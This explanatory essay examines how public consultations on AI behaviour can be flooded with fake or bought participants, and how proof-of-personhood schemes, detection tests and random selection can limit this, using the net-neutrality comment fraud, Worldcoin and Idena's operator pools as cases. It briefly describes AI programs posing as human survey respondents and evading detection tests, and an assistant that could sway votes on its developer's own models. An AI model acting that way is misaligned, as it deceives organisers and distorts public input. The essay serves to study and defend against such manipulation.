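The broadband companies' campaign used lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketing. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million over bogus comments, and that the Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. As at Op4G, people paid to deliver participants had invented them. A developer or campaign group that pays a contractor to gather votes could end up with fake ones in the same way, without having asked for them.

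Officials can weigh the arguments in public comments without counting the comments as votes. If they had counted them, the rules discussed earlier would have been of little use, because about four in five comments were fake and supermajority rules break down when the share of fakes reaches one third.

The 2017 flood came before chatbots. In most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people submitted the text by hand, but a research survey from September 2025 appears to have been flooded automatically. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes how researchers posted a link to the first of three survey rounds meant to find agreement on foot care, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

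Nothing suggests that anyone had an interest in the outcome of that survey. The flood was also easy to notice because it was so large. Thirty extra responses spread over the first three weeks would have made up almost half the total and might well have been mistaken for a good turnout.

### The checks in AI exercises

The screening questions, 30-vote minimum and moderation in the 2023 exercise suited the spam and confused entries seen in its pilots, but they would work less well against the fakes described here. Bogus respondents tend to claim whatever seems likely to get them in, so a screening question about generative AI can let them through while excluding honest people who haven't heard of it. A program could cast 30 votes for almost nothing. Moderators would catch gibberish, but Westwood's program writes short, sensible answers that match the invented person's education.

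The team seems to have removed 8.4 per cent of accounts as invalid. That is a little above the range Pew found in 2020 and less than half the share that fell for Mercer's trap questions. This doesn't show that the team missed anyone, since PureSpectrum may have supplied better participants than Pew's sources did. Outsiders can't judge whether the team removed the right accounts, but they can use the published data to compare the results with and without them.

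Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise could write their own criteria for a good reply, so typing tests could be used to look for fake participants. The exercise's weak point might be the small number of people from each country. About 1,000 people took part across 19 countries, an average of roughly 53 per country, so six fake accounts would make up more than a tenth of an average country's sample. The communities in the Collective Intelligence Project's trials, such as Sri Lankan journalists, may be harder to infiltrate if their members know one another.

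Westwood recommends that researchers ask panel companies how often they recheck members' identities, how many surveys each member has recently taken, and whether members are answering from the country where they registered. Organisers of an AI exercise could publish the companies' answers with the results. They would be wiser to keep their detection tests secret until voting closes and use different ones next time, since the one agent that Zhang and colleagues failed to detect was built by someone who knew every test.

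## What do proof of personhood and random selection add?

Organisers can use detection tests to find fake participants who have already joined. They can also act earlier, by limiting each person to one account or by inviting people at random. Both defences change who is counted without changing the aggregation rule.

### One account per person

The simplest limit is one account per phone number. Texting someone a code confirms that they can receive messages at that number, but not that they have no other account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that virtual numbers are easy to get and that numbers aren't scarce enough to show that accounts belong to different people. The researchers who attacked Community Notes offline priced ten numbers at $30 a month. Requiring a number also takes some privacy from honest participants, because companies can use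 it to track someone across websites.

A passport or driving licence is harder to duplicate. Services often ask for a photo of the document and a matching selfie. This reveals exactly who the person is, although the organisers of a vote on AI principles need to know only that each voter is a person who hasn't already voted. The check can also be fooled, since AI tools can produce the selfie and criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. It also shuts out the roughly 850 million people who have no official identity document.

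Biometric schemes check people's bodies instead. Worldcoin, the largest, scans people's irises and stores a code made from each scan so that it can check whether it has already registered that eye. It had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. People have to get to a scanner and trust the company with data about their irises, which they can't change if the data leak. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) cites reports that people were selling their Worldcoin identities, at one point allegedly for $30 each.

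Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. Someone enrols with an issuer, perhaps a government office that already gives each resident one tax number. The issuer checks that they haven't enrolled before and gives them a digital credential to keep on their phone. When they join a vote, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing anything else, to show the organiser that they hold a valid credential and haven't used it in this vote. The organiser doesn't learn their name, and the issuer doesn't learn that they voted. Even if the two compare records, they shouldn't be able to match the voter to the credential.

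The design assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break the cryptography. The first assumption helps only if enrolment depends on something that happened in person, such as getting a passport. The second depends on which cryptography the issuer uses, and issuers would have to keep checking that it still holds as AI improves.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person. But if an exercise accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts, and two people could supply the bloc of ten in the running example. Accepting only one issuer prevents this, but it gives that issuer the power to exclude people or create false credentials. OpenAI might also struggle to convince the losing side that an exercise relying on Worldcoin was fair, because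 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company that led Worldcoin's early development.

Requiring proof of personhood would, for now, exclude a great many people. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) notes that proof-of-personhood schemes are not yet widely used. It also describes a looser alternative, Gitcoin's identity check (now called Human Passport), which accepts biometrics, vouching by other people, or online activity.

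Bennett and colleagues argue that proof of personhood protects a vote only if getting extra credentials costs more than capturing the vote is worth. At $30 each, 100 identities would cost $3,000. That is ten times the price of renting 100 phone numbers for a month, but it would hardly deter a company.

### How operators took over accounts on Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tried to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards without using documents or scans. Every one to three weeks, all its members took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other members, each a set of photographs that formed a story in only one of two orders.

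Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots did not manage to create fake accounts during the period they studied, which ended in May 2022. Today's AI models are much better at interpreting images, so the same puzzles might not keep them out. Everyone had to start the test at the same time, which stopped people from running many accounts. Anecdotally, a few unusually quick people managed two accounts and a very few managed three.

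The designers also made accounts hard to sell. The network locked 20 per cent of everything an account earned, and withdrawing that money closed the account. A seller could therefore take the buyer's payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with a closed account. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, this risk was enough to discourage trading.

Operators got around Idena's safeguard by paying people to keep taking its tests. The operator held the private key, the secret code that controls an account, and some used altered software that hid the key from the person taking the test. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team they had found more than 500 people willing to do this. An account typically earned $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every few weeks. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an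 operator could pay local rates and keep the rest.

In March 2021 the community tried to make these pools visible by letting accounts formally join one. The operator of a pool received its accounts' earnings, but each pool got only one vote. Formal pools were also cheaper to run, because the operator no longer had to run a separate program for each account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent of the network.

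Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In each pool, accounts had joined or closed at the same time or one right after another, and earnings went to the operator, which suggests that the operator held the accounts' keys. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, leaving 23 operators. In May 2022 these operators controlled at least 40 per cent of accounts and the distribution of about 48 per cent of rewards. Three of them controlled 19 per cent of accounts.

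Each pool had one vote, so all the pools of more than 15 accounts together had only 2.4 per cent of the votes. People outside the pools had 27 per cent of the accounts and 89 per cent of the votes. If every account had kept its vote, the operators could have controlled 40 per cent of the votes. The one-vote rule worked because operators saved money by declaring their pools, but someone buying votes on AI principles would have a strong reason to hide theirs.

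The evidence that operators held the keys is stronger than the evidence about what test-takers understood. Some may have handed over their keys willingly to save trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues think most did not understand what they were giving up. One of their reasons is that nobody seems to have advertised a key-keeping service or complained publicly about a bad one. Two of the three authors own Idena's tokens and one of them founded the network, but their findings are unfavourable to it.

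### Sybil resistance and collusion resistance

A system resists sybils if each account belongs to a different person. It resists collusion if people can't gain an unfair advantage by coordinating their votes. Idena came close to resisting sybils but not to resisting collusion. If an operator paid ten people to take the tests for the ten accounts in the running example, each account would belong to a different person and pass every identity check, but the operator would still control all ten votes.

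Adler and colleagues recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove their identity again, which makes stolen or borrowed credentials less useful. On Idena, though, operators paid people to provide this regular proof. Secret ballots don't solve the problem either, because an operator who has a person's key casts the vote directly and doesn't need proof of how that person voted.

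A single exercise on AI behaviour may be easier to attack than Idena was, because the attacker needs people's help only once. If people would lend their credentials for $2 each, a hundred credentials would cost the attacker $200, plus the effort of finding those people. Paying participants wouldn't necessarily stop this, since they could collect both the organisers' fee and the attacker's $2.

Neither identity checks nor voting records can reliably distinguish an operator with a hundred keys from a trade union that advises a hundred members how to vote, even though the union's members can ignore the advice.

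People may also let an AI agent vote for them. Adler and colleagues suggest using credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person, but they acknowledge that someone could sign up in person and then secretly let an agent take over. Services would have to look for signs of this, such as an account being active at all hours. Each person would still have only one vote, but if many participants used the same assistant and didn't check its choices, its developer could gain influence over the result without creating any fake accounts, which would be especially awkward in a vote on how the developer's own models should behave.

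### Looking for sybils in voting records

Organisers who can't verify identities may try to spot fake accounts by their behaviour. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, look for fake blockchain accounts set up to collect free tokens. They compare when accounts first transacted, first received money for fees, joined the giveaway and last transacted, and examine the amounts and the network of transfers. Most AI exercises have much less data than a blockchain provides, although login times could serve a similar purpose.

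*New Online Communities* describes Quinn DuPont's attempt to find sybils mainly from votes on Snapshot, a site that thousands of blockchain organisations use. DuPont trained a neural network on who had voted on which proposals, when, and with how much voting power, then grouped accounts with similar records. In a run on 300,000 votes, the method flagged 9,947 potential sybils among the 69,150 voters without a registered name, or about one in seven.

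DuPont defined sybils as clusters of very similar anonymous voters and accepted that a cluster might be several people acting together, so the result is not a count of fake accounts. DuPont had no list of known fakes to check the results against, and acknowledges that the method still needs proper validation. The published totals also don't fit together well. Merging 9,947 accounts into the 301 clusters reported should shrink the network by about 11 per cent, but the reported reduction is 3.7 per cent.

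The method depends heavily on the analyst's choices. DuPont discarded unusually large clusters, including one with 41,149 members in a network of about 90,000 voters and proposals. This kept the method from possibly treating a large group of ordinary voters as one person's fake accounts, but it might also let an attacker who controlled enough accounts escape notice.

Even a fairly accurate detector will flag mostly real people when fakes are rare. Suppose an exercise has 1,000 real participants and ten fake accounts, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real people. It flags nine fakes and 50 real people, so about 85 per cent of the accounts it flags are genuine. These mistakes will affect close-knit communities most, as discounts for correlated voters do.

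Using more data can help, but honest voters lose some privacy. DuPont also looked at what was in voters' wallets, though not in the final method. One anonymous voter held tokens for shares in properties at particular addresses in Detroit, which might be enough to identify the voter.

When a detector flags an account, asking its holder for stronger proof of personhood is safer than deleting the account. Real members of a close-knit community could then keep their votes, while one person with ten accounts would have to find nine other people to keep them all. Most participants would never have to show a document. But the people asked for proof would still come disproportionately from minorities, and an operator who had paid ten real people could ask them to pass the extra check too.

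### Invitation by lot

Random selection limits a bloc's share of the places whether its members are paid, organised or simply like-minded. If a bloc makes up 10 per cent of the population and everyone who receives an invitation accepts, it can expect 10 per cent of the places. It may get more by chance, but a much larger share is very unlikely in a large sample. The table gives the probabilities for a bloc of this size.

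| Bloc's share of the sample | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12% | 20% | 1.7% |
| More than 15% | 4% | Less than 1 in a million |
| More than 20% | 0.08% | Less than 1 in a billion billion |

X's population sample filtering relies on the same arithmetic. It keeps a bloc from becoming over-represented but doesn't make the aggregation rule safer. A bloc that makes up a tenth of the population can still do whatever the rule allows a tenth of the participants to do. Filtering helps most against small campaigns. In a country of 20 million people, 10,000 activists could swamp an open poll, but random samples of 1,000 people would include, on average, one activist for every two samples.

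These probabilities apply to the people invited, not to those who accept. Suppose 1 per cent of ordinary people accept an invitation, compared with 3 per cent of the bloc. The bloc then makes up 25 per cent of those who accept, and inviting more people won't reduce that share. A higher response rate among ordinary people limits how large the bloc's share can get. If every bloc member accepts, the bloc makes up 16 per cent of those who accept when 60 per cent of ordinary people also accept, but 92 per cent when only 1 per cent do.

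An assembly in Taiwan shows how low response rates can be. On 23 March 2024, 447 citizens met online in small groups to discuss how to use AI against deepfakes and other false information, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participedia, an online collection of public participation projects, reports that the organisers had texted 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. That is less than 1 per cent, although some of the numbers may not have been in use.

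Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says the organisers then drew 447 of the respondents at random, so that the group matched the population by gender, education, place of residence and occupation, among other things. (Tang mentions thousands of valid responses, which doesn't quite fit the figure of 1,760.) Such matching corrects only the imbalances that organisers measure. If the bloc makes up a quarter of the respondents in every age group and occupation, it will make up about a quarter of the assembly too.

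The assembly may not have been a simple cross-section of the public either. According to Participedia, 12 of the assembly's 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists experts, scholars and digital professionals among those invited. Experts can improve a discussion, but choosing them gives the organiser influence that a lottery would have removed. There is no sign that anyone tried to manipulate the assembly.

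It would have been expensive to rig with fake accounts. If each number in use had a one in 100 chance of receiving a text, an attacker with 1,000 numbers would get about ten invitations and, after accepting them all, could expect two or three of the 447 places. Getting a tenth of the places would take almost 20,000 numbers, which would cost about $59,000 at $3 each. The attacker would also need a person, or a convincing AI imitation of one, to attend an afternoon of live discussion for each place.

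However, a lottery can't correct a bad list. In a random sample of Idena's accounts in May 2022, at least 40 per cent would on average have belonged to the 23 operators. Organisers need a reliable population register, a trustworthy set of credentials or some other list on which each person appears once. Phone numbers only approximate this, since some people have two and others have none.

An attacker can also wait until after the draw and approach the people selected. In an assembly of 447, they would then need to win over only 45 people to have a tenth of the members, whereas before the draw they would have to win over a tenth of the population to expect the same share. Keeping members' names private until the assembly ends makes them harder to find, although members can still tell people they have been chosen.
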